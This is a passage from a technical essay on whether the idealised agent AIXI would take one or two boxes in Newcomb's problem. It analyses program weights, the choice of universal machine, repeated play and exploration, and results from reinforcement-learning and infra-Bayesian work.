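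where the covariance measures how far ω and *A* tend to rise and fall together, according to the agent. Under Hoang's assumptions this covariance is exactly σ². Under strong inaccessibility it is zero. It can even be negative, if the agent thinks the predictor tends to misjudge agents like it, and EDT then favours two boxes by more than $1,000. Hoang likewise observes that the predictor needn't really be Bayesian, provided that its forecast stays strongly correlated with the player's decision given the player's data. How players with quite different data or priors should choose is a problem Hoang leaves open.

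The other assumption is that the player has imperfect knowledge of its own decision, so *p* is neither 0 nor 1. Hoang assumes this to avoid undefined probabilities, such as the probability of a full box given one-boxing when *p* is 0. Hoang also argues that the assumption is realistic, because the decision system may change slightly in the seconds after the epistemic system inspects it and before it chooses. This argument is reasonable for brains and machines, but it has little force for an agent outside the world whose rule is a fixed piece of mathematics.

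Hoang also mentions that a player may know its own algorithm and inputs and still have to run the algorithm to find out what it will do. Better hardware would reduce this uncertainty. Even a hypercomputer can't always predict what it will do without running its algorithm, but this choice may be easy to foresee. An agent that accepts the dominance argument, and knows that it does, can be practically certain that it will take both boxes.

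Such an agent can keep a tiny probability of one-boxing in its model, which makes the comparison possible again. In the last row of the table, where *p* is 0.01%, σ has to be more than three times as large as *p*. The agent must therefore take seriously the possibility that the predictor has data pointing strongly to a choice the agent is almost certain it won't make. If the agent has examined its own rule and found no sign of such a choice, it has little reason to expect the predictor to have such data. This reasoning doesn't apply to AIXI, which assigns no probabilities to its own actions and so has neither a *p* nor a σ.

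### A thousand correct forecasts about other players

An agent that has no direct knowledge of the predictor's data would probably judge the predictor by its record. For example, the agent might watch 1,000 other players before making its own choice. Each time, it sees the predictor put the money in the box or leave it out, then sees the player's choice and the result. About half the players take one box, and all 1,000 predictions are correct. The agent's own boxes are prepared before it starts watching, and they stay in view the whole time without anyone touching them.

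The predictor's record rules out luck. A hypothesis that lists the forecasts and the choices separately takes about 2,000 bits, while one that derives both from a common source takes only about 1,000, so Solomonoff induction gives the common source about 2^1,000 times more weight. This argument depends on some players having taken one box and others both. If all of them had taken both, the predictor could have earned a perfect record by leaving every opaque box empty.

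But the common source lies in the other players, and this agent is unlike them. A person who watched a program correctly predict what a thousand short programs would do from their code would hardly conclude that it could predict people. Yet people are at least made of the same kind of physical parts as computers, while an uncomputable agent outside the world lacks even that similarity to the players it has watched.

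Neal calculates how much an unusual player should discount a predictor's record. In one example, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and a player knows it has a characteristic that only 20% of players share. If the player has no prior idea how often players with and without it take one box, it should estimate the predictor's accuracy in its own case at about 56%. Even after this large discount, EDT would still recommend one box.

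An agent outside the world might discount the record much more heavily than a member of a minority would. Let *c* be its probability that the predictor's skill extends to it, and suppose that otherwise the forecast tells it nothing. After 1,000 correct forecasts, EDT favors one-boxing if *c* is above roughly one in a thousand, so an EDT agent would take both boxes only if it were more than about 99.9% sure that the predictor's skill doesn't extend to it.

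Being different from the players is hardly enough for that much confidence, but knowing the predictor's method might be. Suppose the agent has watched the same players with the same information and discovers that the predictor scans their brains for a certain pattern. The agent has no brain in that world, so the scan can't reveal anything about its choice. Another million correct forecasts by the same method wouldn't change that. If the agent never finds out how the predictor works, it can't rule out a method that also applies to itself, such as reasoning from a player's goals.

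A record of failed predictions wouldn't easily show that the agent was inaccessible to the predictor. Suppose the predictor had played many games with agents of exactly this kind and had been right half the time. After 1,000 games, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, far too wide to distinguish 50% from 50.05%. Distinguishing them with ordinary statistical confidence would take around four million games. In practice, the agent would have to use its knowledge of what information can reach the predictor to learn that it was inaccessible.

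Watching 1,000 games also sets this agent apart from the other players, who had no such opportunity. A lottery could remove that difference. The predictor might give each player a 1-in-2,000 chance of watching games before playing, and the agent might see another player win the lottery and then see the predictor forecast that player's choice correctly. The agent would still differ from the other players because it is uncomputable and they are not.

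### When the player can't be predicted

Some philosophers would say that an agent with no link to the forecast isn't facing Newcomb's problem. Neal requires the predictor to be accurate about the particular player, given everything that player knows. A game-show contestant in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal quotes and criticises, doesn't meet this requirement. The predictor has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can tell before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. An agent that knows the predictor has no information about it doesn't meet the requirement either.

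The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives five conditions for a Newcomb problem, which the blogger thiagovscoelho sets out. The strongly inaccessible agent's case meets three of them: two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty, one-boxing with a full box beats two-boxing with an empty one, and the act does not cause the state of the box. It fails the other two, because the state does not depend probabilistically on the act, and CDT and EDT do not give conflicting advice.

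thiagovscoelho goes further and argues that nobody can rationally believe that they face Newcomb's problem. To know in advance that the forecast will match the choice, a player would need to know of some mechanism connecting them. If that mechanism settles the choice regardless of what the player thinks, there is nothing left to decide. If the player's thinking still makes a difference, the player can't know beforehand that the forecast will match. This seems too quick. Someone can know that two working calculators will agree before either has finished the sum, and a forecast could match a choice because the predictor has correctly followed the very reasoning that produces it. For the strongly inaccessible agent, however, there is no such mechanism, so it would be irrational for the agent to expect a match.

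Lewis was less strict about what counts as Newcomb's problem. He considered players whose partners are too unlike them, or too random, to reach the 50.05% threshold. He called their situation a "non-problem", because the same choice is rational on every conception of rationality, but allowed that it might still legitimately count as a version of Newcomb's problem.

This case helps show what the puzzle depends on. The prizes are the same, the predictor still acts first, and taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The only difference is that the agent's choice is no longer evidence of what was predicted, so EDT stops recommending one box. The disagreement between CDT and EDT therefore can't come from the size of the prizes or the timing alone.

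A two-boxer can't use this result against one-boxers in the standard problem, because one-boxers can accept it and still favor taking one box when the predictor has information about the agent. The objection also doesn't apply to the weakly inaccessible agent. If that agent doesn't know the forecast and believes that the predictor reasons reliably from the agent's specification, it meets all five of Bermúdez's conditions, and the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers still applies to it despite its hypercomputation.

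## Whether the agent's own world models would tie its choice to the box

A CDT agent's decision rule requires it to hold the contents of the box fixed, but AIXI's rule does not. AIXI feeds each action into its environment programs and adds up the weighted rewards, so it holds the contents fixed only to the extent that those programs do. A predictor trying to prove that AIXI will take both boxes has to assume that nearly all of the programs hold the contents fixed. Some people reject this assumption and think that AIXI's own calculation would lead it to take one box, without using EDT or FDT.

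### Full-box, empty-box and linked programs

Suppose AIXI plays Newcomb's problem once, as its last action, so that only the money from this game matters. Every environment program that has matched AIXI's percepts so far must now output what AIXI sees when the opaque box opens. Whatever AIXI does, a *full-box program* shows the million and an *empty-box program* shows an empty box. A *linked program* reads AIXI's action from its input, then shows the million if AIXI takes one box and an empty box if it takes both.

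| Environment program | Take one box | Take both boxes | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Empty-box | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Linked | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Let *F*, *E* and *L* be the shares of the total weight that go to full-box, empty-box and linked programs, so that they add up to 1. With *R* for the large prize and *r* for the small one, the two actions are worth

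$$V(\text{one box}) = (F + L)\,R, \qquad V(\text{both boxes}) = F\,R + r.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *LR* − *r*. AIXI therefore takes one box if and only if *L* is above *r*/*R*, which is 0.001 with the standard prizes. How the rest of the weight divides between full and empty boxes doesn't affect the choice. If *L* is 0.002 and the rest divides evenly, taking one box is worth $501,000 and taking both is worth $500,000.

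A CDT agent that suspects its choice determines the contents has the same threshold. For AIXI, though, the threshold can be stated as a program length, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose that linking the box to the action takes *k* extra bits, so that linked programs have 2 to the power −*k* times the combined weight of the full-box and empty-box programs that otherwise match them. AIXI then takes one box if *k* is 9, which makes *L* 1/513, but both if *k* is 10, which makes *L* 1/1,025. With a billion dollars in the opaque box, it would still take one box at 19 bits.

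AIXI can't take it as given that the contents are already settled, because its mixture gives some weight to every computable hypothesis that fits its history. *L* is therefore never zero. The two-boxing argument requires the agent to know that its choice doesn't affect the box, which for AIXI can only mean that *L* is small enough. If *L* were too large, AIXI would take one box even when the predictor had no information about it, and would lose $1,000.

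Some programs favour two-boxing because they link the box to the action the wrong way round, so that it is full only if AIXI takes both. If *C* is the weight of these programs, AIXI takes one box only when *L* − *C* is above *r*/*R*. A rule that reverses the match need not be much longer than one that makes it. If the two were equally long, their weights would cancel, and AIXI would take both boxes however large the prize. The case for one-boxing therefore requires some reason for AIXI to expect a match rather than a mismatch, such as the predictor's record with other players.

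### What the chronological rule forbids

The chronological condition that Leike and Hutter use, under which an action can't affect earlier percepts, allows linked programs. Suppose the predictor fills the box in cycle 5 and AIXI chooses in cycle 9. AIXI sees the box's contents in the percept that follows its choice, also in cycle 9. Although percepts 1 to 8 can't depend on the choice, this one can, just as a reward can depend on pulling a lever.

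So the rule forbids a program in which the predictor smiles at AIXI in cycle 6 if the box is full, and the box is full only if AIXI takes one box in cycle 9, because the smile would depend on a later action. In a linked program, the contents can't leave any trace that AIXI could notice before it chooses. If AIXI has already heard a bundle of notes drop into the box, a linked program must include that sound whichever action comes next, and must also include some way for the box to turn out empty.

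Since the rule doesn't cover what is in a closed box, a linked program can set the contents either before or after the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter describe a machine that reads actions only up to cycle *t* before it produces percept *t*. On this machine, a linked program can't record "full" or "empty" in cycle 5, so it has to leave the contents blank until it reads the action in cycle 9. In Hutter's version of the equation, a program receives the whole sequence of actions at once, so it could look ahead to cycle 9 and set the contents in cycle 5, as long as nothing it prints before the choice reveals them.

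These two programs print the same percepts for every sequence of actions, although one seems to contain backward causation and the other seems only to decide an unseen fact late. AIXI's formula uses only the percepts a program prints and the program's length.

### Why linked programs might have enough weight

The first argument for taking linked programs seriously starts from determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world in which a player takes one box and a world in which the same player takes two must have differed from the beginning. A predictor that examined the early state of either world could have foreseen the choice. AIXI can't model the process that produces its own action, so it supplies the action as an input. On this view, a linked program crudely summarizes the fact that worlds with different actions have different pasts and different forecasts.

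A program also doesn't need to track what is in a closed box. It might consist of axioms describing the physical world, with each of AIXI's actions added as an axiom about the wires that carry its signals. When a percept is due, the program searches for a proof of what AIXI's sensors show, and it proves nothing about the box until the box opens. If one of its axioms is that the predictor is right, it then derives that the box is full if AIXI took one box and empty if AIXI took both.

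In a closely related result, Everitt and colleagues prove that removing a hidden state from a model can change what CDT recommends. In one model of Newcomb's problem, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the player's choice matches its contents 99% of the time. Averaging over the contents gives a second model with only actions and percepts, in which taking one box leads to a million with probability 0.99 and taking both does so with probability 0.01. EDT recommends the same choice in both models. CDT recommends two boxes in the first and one in the second, because the second has no hidden state to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller must decide what belongs in the hidden state, and that how to decide this in general is an open question. AIXI has no modeller to make that decision. Its mixture contains both models, with weights that depend on their lengths.

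The code needed for a link may also be short. One proposal adds a single instruction to a full-box program, making it loop forever if the forecast differs from the action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI's environments may stop producing percepts, which can be interpreted as the end of the environment or the death of the agent. AIXI gets no further reward after that. The altered program therefore pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and nothing for taking both. This favours one-boxing slightly more than a linked program does, but for the odd reason that taking both boxes ends the world.

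### The cost of a special case

Ten bits is very little code, since a single character of ordinary text usually takes eight. A short instruction might take a hundred bits, which would reduce a program's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Much of this extra length comes from specifying where the link goes. Every environment program already needs code to connect AIXI's actions to the world, perhaps by setting the voltage on the wires of a robot arm. A linked program must also connect the same input to the contents of a particular box, for one agent on one occasion. If it identifies the occasion by cycle number, a typical number below 1,000 takes about ten bits, which would use up the whole allowance, and a typical number below a million takes about twenty. A program might save some of these bits by referring to an event it already computes, such as the opening of the box.

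Evidence changes the relative weights of two programs only if they print different percepts. A linked program and an otherwise identical full-box program print the same percepts until AIXI has chosen, so even a lifetime of webcam footage would not change the ratio between their weights. AIXI therefore can't make up for a handicap of a hundred bits by gathering evidence before it chooses, even though a webcam supplies far more than a hundred bits in a fraction of a second. In a single game, the dispute is entirely about the lengths of the programs.

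A record of a thousand correct forecasts about other players adds little support for linked programs, in which the box's contents depend on AIXI's action. A program can compute those players' choices, and the forecasts, from the state of their brains. AIXI's action comes from outside the program, so the same code doesn't produce a forecast that varies with it. If the predictor instead reasons about AIXI's equation, the program can simulate that reasoning, but the result is one definite forecast, so the box is either full or empty regardless of what AIXI does. The program would still need extra code to link the forecast to AIXI's action.

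Someone could reply that full-box and empty-box programs are the ones that need an exception, because a program might contain the bare rule that the opaque box always matches the player's choice, and they would have to exempt AIXI from it. This seems to be the strongest argument for linked programs, and it would also explain why they should outweigh contrary ones. However, the bare rule doesn't describe how the predictor walks, talks or examines the players, so the program needs other code for that. The rule also does badly if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. With ten wrong forecasts in a thousand games, the program would need about 78 bits just to specify which ten were wrong. A program that simulated the predictor's actual method might produce the same mistakes without listing them.

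The case against linked programs therefore looks stronger, at least for an AIXI that has learned a lot about an orderly physical world. It isn't conclusive, because nobody has calculated the programs' lengths and the weights of different linked programs add up. Eight different links between the box and the action, each adding 12 bits to a program's length, would together have as much weight as one that added nine.

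Some of these ways don't need strange physics. The predictor could be a magician who slips the money in or out after seeing the choice. AIXI can rule out the crudest tricks by watching the box, but a person who had seen a thousand correct forecasts might well think the odds of a clever trick were better than one in a thousand. If AIXI's mixture also gave a trick that much weight, AIXI would take one box for an ordinary causal reason.

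Part of the disagreement is about what AIXI must believe to know that it is playing Newcomb's problem. One side says it must be convinced that the box's contents are already settled, which gives nearly all the weight to full-box and empty-box programs. The other side says it must be convinced that the predictor is reliable, which favours programs in which the prediction matches whichever action AIXI takes. A human player can believe both, because she can think of her choice and the prediction as having a common cause. AIXI can't, because nothing in any of its programs causes its action. In a full-box program, the predictor would be wrong if AIXI took both boxes, and in an empty-box program, it would be wrong if AIXI took only one. A linked program keeps the predictor right in both cases, but only by making the contents depend on AIXI's later action.

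AIXI might never notice its mistake. If it takes both boxes and finds $1,000, a program in which the box is empty whatever AIXI does will have predicted that perfectly, and so will a program that links the box's contents to AIXI's choice. As Leike and Hutter point out, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't.

### Conditioning the reward on the action

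There is a more direct calculation that makes AIXI take one box. It treats each program as having no input and printing a complete history, with AIXI's actions included. After the history so far, a program can continue with either action, followed by either a full or an empty box. Writing *p* for the weight of each combination, the expected rewards are

$$V(\text{one box}) = \frac{p(\text{one, full})}{p(\text{one, full}) + p(\text{one, empty})}\,R$$

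$$V(\text{both boxes}) = \frac{p(\text{both, full})}{p(\text{both, full}) + p(\text{both, empty})}\,R + r$$

The argument is that if AIXI has good evidence that the predictor is reliable, histories in which the forecast is wrong must have little weight. If they have 1% of the weight for each action, the formulas give $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT gives for a 99% accurate predictor.

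The calculation is EDT's too. It isn't AIXI's actual rule, because AIXI's programs take actions as inputs and assign them no probability. But one can build an agent that does calculate this way. Wyeth and Hutter define one, called *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to whole sequences of actions and percepts. The two agents weigh their hypotheses differently at the moment of choice:

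$$\text{AIXI:} \quad w_i \, \nu_i(\text{percepts so far, given actions so far})$$

$$\text{Joint AIXI:} \quad w_i \, \nu_i(\text{actions and percepts so far}) \, \nu_i(\text{next action} \mid \text{history})$$

Here *wᵢ* is the prior weight of hypothesis *i*, ν*ᵢ* gives that hypothesis's probabilities, and each agent rescales its weights to add up to 1. The agents differ because of the last factor in the second line, which shifts joint AIXI's weight toward the hypotheses that gave a higher probability to the action it is considering.

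Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. In one, the box is full and the agent takes one box with probability 0.99. In the other, the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes with probability 0.99. Joint AIXI raises the probability of the full-box hypothesis to 99% when it considers taking one box and lowers it to 1% when it considers taking both, so it takes one. An agent that used AIXI's rule would leave both hypotheses at 50% and take both boxes. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's beliefs as encoding a kind of evidential decision theory.

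An all-powerful agent outside the world probably should not reason like this. Joint AIXI's hypotheses generate its actions as well as its percepts, but its real actions come from a process that none of those hypotheses contains. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can interfere with learning. In their example, the environment simply returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it has seen shrinks toward zero, even though a human would spot the pattern at once. AIXI's own mixture doesn't have this problem, because one of its short programs copies the input.

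The troublesome actions come from an adversary, and joint AIXI might never choose them, so the result doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the probabilities at each step lets it learn any deterministic environment. But they think the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further with agents that predict their own actions, and they defend the evidential reasoning that results. Their agents regard themselves as part of the universe, so they differ from AIXI by more than a small correction. One of the paper's theorems still bears on the inaccessible agent. It shows that a Solomonoff prior over whole universes always implies some mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment,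 meaning that each is evidence about the other. This happens because a universe containing similar agents takes less code to describe. An agent with this prior would start out treating its policy and its surroundings as at least slightly linked, even if the predictor in fact knew nothing about the agent. The theorem doesn't establish whether the link would reach the tenth of a percentage point that matters in this game.

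### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which for AIXI means the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction. Switching machines lengthens the shortest program for any data by at most a constant, the length of a compiler that translates between them, and adds only a limited number of prediction errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

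Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. To build it, they choose any computable policy and add a heavily weighted environment to AIXI's mixture. This environment behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it. AIXI then sticks to the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from it, and since it never departs, it never sees evidence against this penalty. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is the one AIXI would follow on some universal machine. AIXI therefore takes one box on some universal machines and both boxes on others.

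Newcomb's problem doesn't require such drastic threats. Leike and Hutter's construction relies on the fact that one can mix any permitted environment into a universal mixture and still have a universal mixture. Suppose AIXI starts with no more than a negligible weight on linked programs. Add an environment that copies the original mixture until the box opens and then matches the contents to the action, and give it 1% of the new total. Because it has predicted everything as well as the original mixture, it still has 1% when AIXI chooses. The gain from taking one box is then

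$$0.01 \times 999{,}000 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 9{,}000$$

dollars, so AIXI takes one box. This change costs every other hypothesis only about a seventieth of a bit.

Pushing AIXI toward two-boxing can take a larger change to its weights. If linked programs had half the weight, an added empty-box environment would need more than 99.8% of the new total to bring them below one in a thousand. That would shrink the weight of every other hypothesis by a factor of more than 500, or about nine bits.

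One could object that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in bias about Newcomb's problem. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require short compilers to and from some reference machine, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem. They also mention that Markus Müller (2010) tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist.

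A ten-bit difference in program length on one machine could disappear on another that seems equally natural. Switching machines can change the difference in length between a linked program and a full-box program by as much as the combined length of the compilers that translate in each direction, and real compilers are far longer than ten bits. The actual change may be much smaller than this upper limit, because two programs that share almost all their code will usually grow or shrink together. If a link adds hundreds of bits on every machine that a reasonable person would pick, AIXI takes both boxes on all of them, but if it adds only about ten, AIXI's choice depends on the machine.

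AIXI's one-line equation includes a universal machine, *U*, but doesn't specify which one. A predictor that has only the equation can't prove that AIXI will take both boxes, because on some machines it won't. The predictor may still be nearly certain that it will, if it thinks that whoever specified the agent chose an ordinary machine.

### Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem

AIXI considers the possibility that its choice determines the box's contents because its mixture of world models is so broad. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes a game in which any player would have to take that possibility seriously. About half the time, the predictor fills the box in advance, as in the standard problem. Otherwise it waits to see what the player does, then puts in the million only if the player has taken one box. The player can't tell whether the predictor has moved yet.

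There is also a metapredictor with an excellent record of forecasting both the predictor and the player. It announces that either the player will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or the player will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

An EDT agent takes one box. Bostrom argues that any preliminary decision by a causal decision theorist undermines itself. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think that the predictor is still waiting to set the contents, which gives her a causal reason to take one. If she expects to take one, she should think that the contents are already settled, which gives her a reason to take both.

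The one-in-a-thousand threshold shows where this back-and-forth could stop. Suppose the player trusts the metapredictor completely and thinks it will take one box with probability *p*. The probability that the predictor is still waiting is then 1 − *p*, and taking one box has the better expected effects when

$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000,$$

that is, when *p* is below 0.999. At exactly 0.999 the two options are equally good, so a causal decision theorist could settle there, almost certain to take one box but with no reason to prefer it.

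AIXI avoids this circularity because it assigns no probability to its own actions. Its linked programs have the same weight whichever action it is about to take. In Bostrom's game, those programs need no special case, since a predictor that waits to see the choice before acting is ordinary. If they have about half the weight, taking one box is worth roughly $499,000 more than taking both. AIXI therefore takes one box, and a predictor that moved first and could follow this calculation would already have put the million in.

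## Whether repeated play would teach the agent to take one box

AIXI can't gather evidence in a single game about whether the box's contents depend on its action, but it could over a series of games. Some people think repeated play would also settle what AIXI does, since any agent that learns from rewards will notice that one-boxing pays better. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, argues this in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy reasons that realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and that a learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

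Whether it does so depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts, and on whether the agent ever tries taking one box.

### A predictor that goes by past choices

Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box now causes the next opaque box to be full, so the agent gives up $1,000 in this game to gain $1,000,000 in the next. If there are twenty games and the opaque box is empty in the first, an agent that takes one box nineteen times and both boxes in the last game gets $19,001,000. An agent that always takes both gets $20,000.

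A CDT agent would do the same. So would AIXI if it had worked out the predictor's rule, because its environment programs let actions affect later percepts. Nobody has to run the agent or read its specification.

Repeated play does not always favor taking one box. An agent that values the next game's money at less than a thousandth of this game's should take both boxes every time. A known last game can also remove the reason to take one box if the predictor reasons ahead instead of copying the agent's earlier choices. If game 20 is the last, the predictor foresees two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty in that game whatever happens in game 19. The agent then has no reason to take one box in game 19 either, and the same reasoning can extend to the earlier games.

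### Twenty empty boxes

Now suppose the predictor ignores past choices but is right every time for some other reason. AIXI has taken both boxes in twenty games and found the opaque box empty each time. The first game ruled out full-box programs, leaving only empty-box and linked programs.

| Program | Games 1–20, taking both | Game 21, taking both | Game 21, taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-box | $1,000 each | $1,000 | $0 |
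| Linked | $1,000 each | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Both kinds of program predicted all twenty results, so the ratio between their weights hasn't changed. Another thousand games of two-boxing wouldn't change it either. AIXI can learn which kind is right only by taking one box.

Trying this once costs $1,000 if the box is always empty. If the linked programs are right, AIXI gains $999,000 in this game and in every later one. Let *L* be the linked programs' share of the weight and *N* the number of games left, including this one. Trying one box and then acting on the result gains, on average,

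$$L \times N \times 999{,}000 \; - \; (1-L) \times 1{,}000$$

dollars. If the link adds *k* bits to a program's length, the gain is positive when *N* is above 2 to the power *k*, divided by 999.

| Extra bits for the link | Games left for one trial to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,050 |
| 30 | About 1.07 million |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Repetition therefore helps, but each extra bit doubles the number of games AIXI needs ahead of it. Waiting doesn't help, because while AIXI keeps taking both boxes, *L* stays the same and *N* shrinks, so a trial that isn't worthwhile in game 2 won't be worthwhile in game 21. If these are the only hypotheses that matter, an AIXI that has taken both boxes twenty times will never find out what one-boxing would have paid.

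One trial might not be enough. If the predictor predicted whichever choice AIXI had made most often, AIXI would have to take one box twenty-one times in a row, giving up $21,000, before it found that box full.

### When AIXI explores and when it stops

AIXI tries something new only when it expects the benefit, including the value of what it would learn, to outweigh the loss. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example with a simplified agent of this kind. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. The agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay.

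At the start there is a 25% chance that the second action gives a reward immediately. Trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again, even though the action might start giving rewards at step 101.

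This is a general feature of such agents. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of them, includes a theorem that a Bayes-optimal agent considering every computable environment is not guaranteed to end up acting optimally in all of them. At some point the agent judges its current policy good enough. The choice of universal machine can make this problem much worse. With the dogmatic prior that Leike and Hutter describe, the $1,000 from two-boxing could keep AIXI from ever trying one box.

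Unlike AIXI, some agents keep exploring. A *Thompson sampling* agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. With a 20-bit handicap, it would pick a linked program about once in a million draws, and would then take one box. But Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, unless near-maximal reward forever is possible. Taking one box risks only $1,000, but the same rule leads the agent to try everything else. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's reluctance to explore seems reasonable.

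If AIXI did vary its choices and the box's contents always matched them, evidence that the two are linked could build up fast. A program that doesn't read the action may need about one bit per game to specify whether the box is full, whereas a linked program gets this from the action. If the linked program is a hundred bits longer to begin with, a hundred varied games could make up the difference.

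But the reason the choices vary matters. Suppose somebody charges AIXI $2,000 on some days for opening the transparent box, so it takes only the opaque one. A predictor that knows about the charge fills the opaque box on those days. AIXI can then attribute every full box to the charge rather than to its own action, and keep taking both boxes on days without a charge.

### Learning from acts and learning from policies

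Simpler learners, which build no model of the world, track the average reward that followed each action and usually choose the action with the higher average. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that repeating whatever preceded high rewards in similar problems amounts to EDT. The learner picks up the correlation between one-boxing and a full box without learning what causes it.

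In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen tested such learners in a game about underwater robots and leaking oil wells. Leaving a leak alone saved a robot 1,000 regardless of the forecast, but a forecast of "repair" was worth 2,000. Repairing therefore corresponds to taking one box, and the usual formula puts the threshold at 75% accuracy. In results averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds, the learners repaired the leak when the accuracy was well above 75% and left it when the accuracy was well below. Near the threshold, one of them chose roughly at random.

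So far this supports Kosoy's claim. But in 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, got the opposite result for a predictor that foresees the agent's *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box may hold 10. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*, whichever action the agent then happens to draw. The average rewards are

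$$\text{one box: } 10p, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5, \qquad \text{the policy as a whole: } 5 + 5p.$$

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. A learner that nearly always takes one box but occasionally takes both at random gets almost 15 when it takes both, so it starts doing so more often. As its policy changes, the predictor fills the box less often, but taking both boxes still earns 5 more than taking one at every stage. The learner can end up always taking both and earning 5.

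Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this type settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the learner takes under it is the best one available, given that the learner has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually chooses the action it values most and that its estimates become accurate. In their Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring could stay with one box, but only because it hasn't discovered that two-boxing would pay more. In some other games, certain learners never settle on a policy.

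The two results are consistent because the learner runs different experiments in each. Bell and colleagues' predictor doesn't foresee the learner's random departures from the usual choice, so the learner in effect tests both actions with the contents of the boxes held fixed. It finds, as a causal decision theorist would expect, that taking both boxes earns more. If the predictor also foresees each departure, the contents change with the action, and the learner can never make that comparison. Bell and colleagues note that the agent faces an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably.

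AIXI doesn't choose at random, except perhaps to break ties, so a predictor that knew its whole policy would know each of its actions. If AIXI explored enough against that predictor, it could learn to take one box.

### An infra-Bayesian agent

Kosoy's own theory describes a different kind of learner, the *infra-Bayesian* agent. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and maximises its average reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can also have hypotheses that leave some things open, without assigning probabilities to them. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case that its hypotheses allow. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

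Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and had it play Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's probability *p* of taking one box, and forecast one-boxing with probability

$$p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha),$$

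where α is its accuracy, from 0.5 to 1. A policy's expected reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 − *p* for the transparent box. One-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible reward.

The experiment doesn't show an agent learning to take one box. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning probably had little effect on its choice either, since the agent had no uncertainty about the rules. It took one box because it compared whole policies and knew that the forecast depended on them.

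Aryal and colleagues also did not run a classical agent on Newcomb's problem. They discuss CDT and EDT agents only in words, and think that EDT takes one box for the wrong reason. The classical agents they ran were Bayesian learners in other games. In one game, the higher-reward option of two was usually a trap that could lose the agent 1,000. A Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly made traps rare had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The rate was 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent lost a median of 39.6 in expected reward by being cautious, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

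Kosoy has also suggested how an agent of this kind could learn to deal with a much weaker predictor, one that can simulate the agent only when the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent could learn that when it avoids such programs and takes one box, the box is full. AIXI couldn't learn this, because none of its hypotheses describes its own computation.

### If the policy is out of reach

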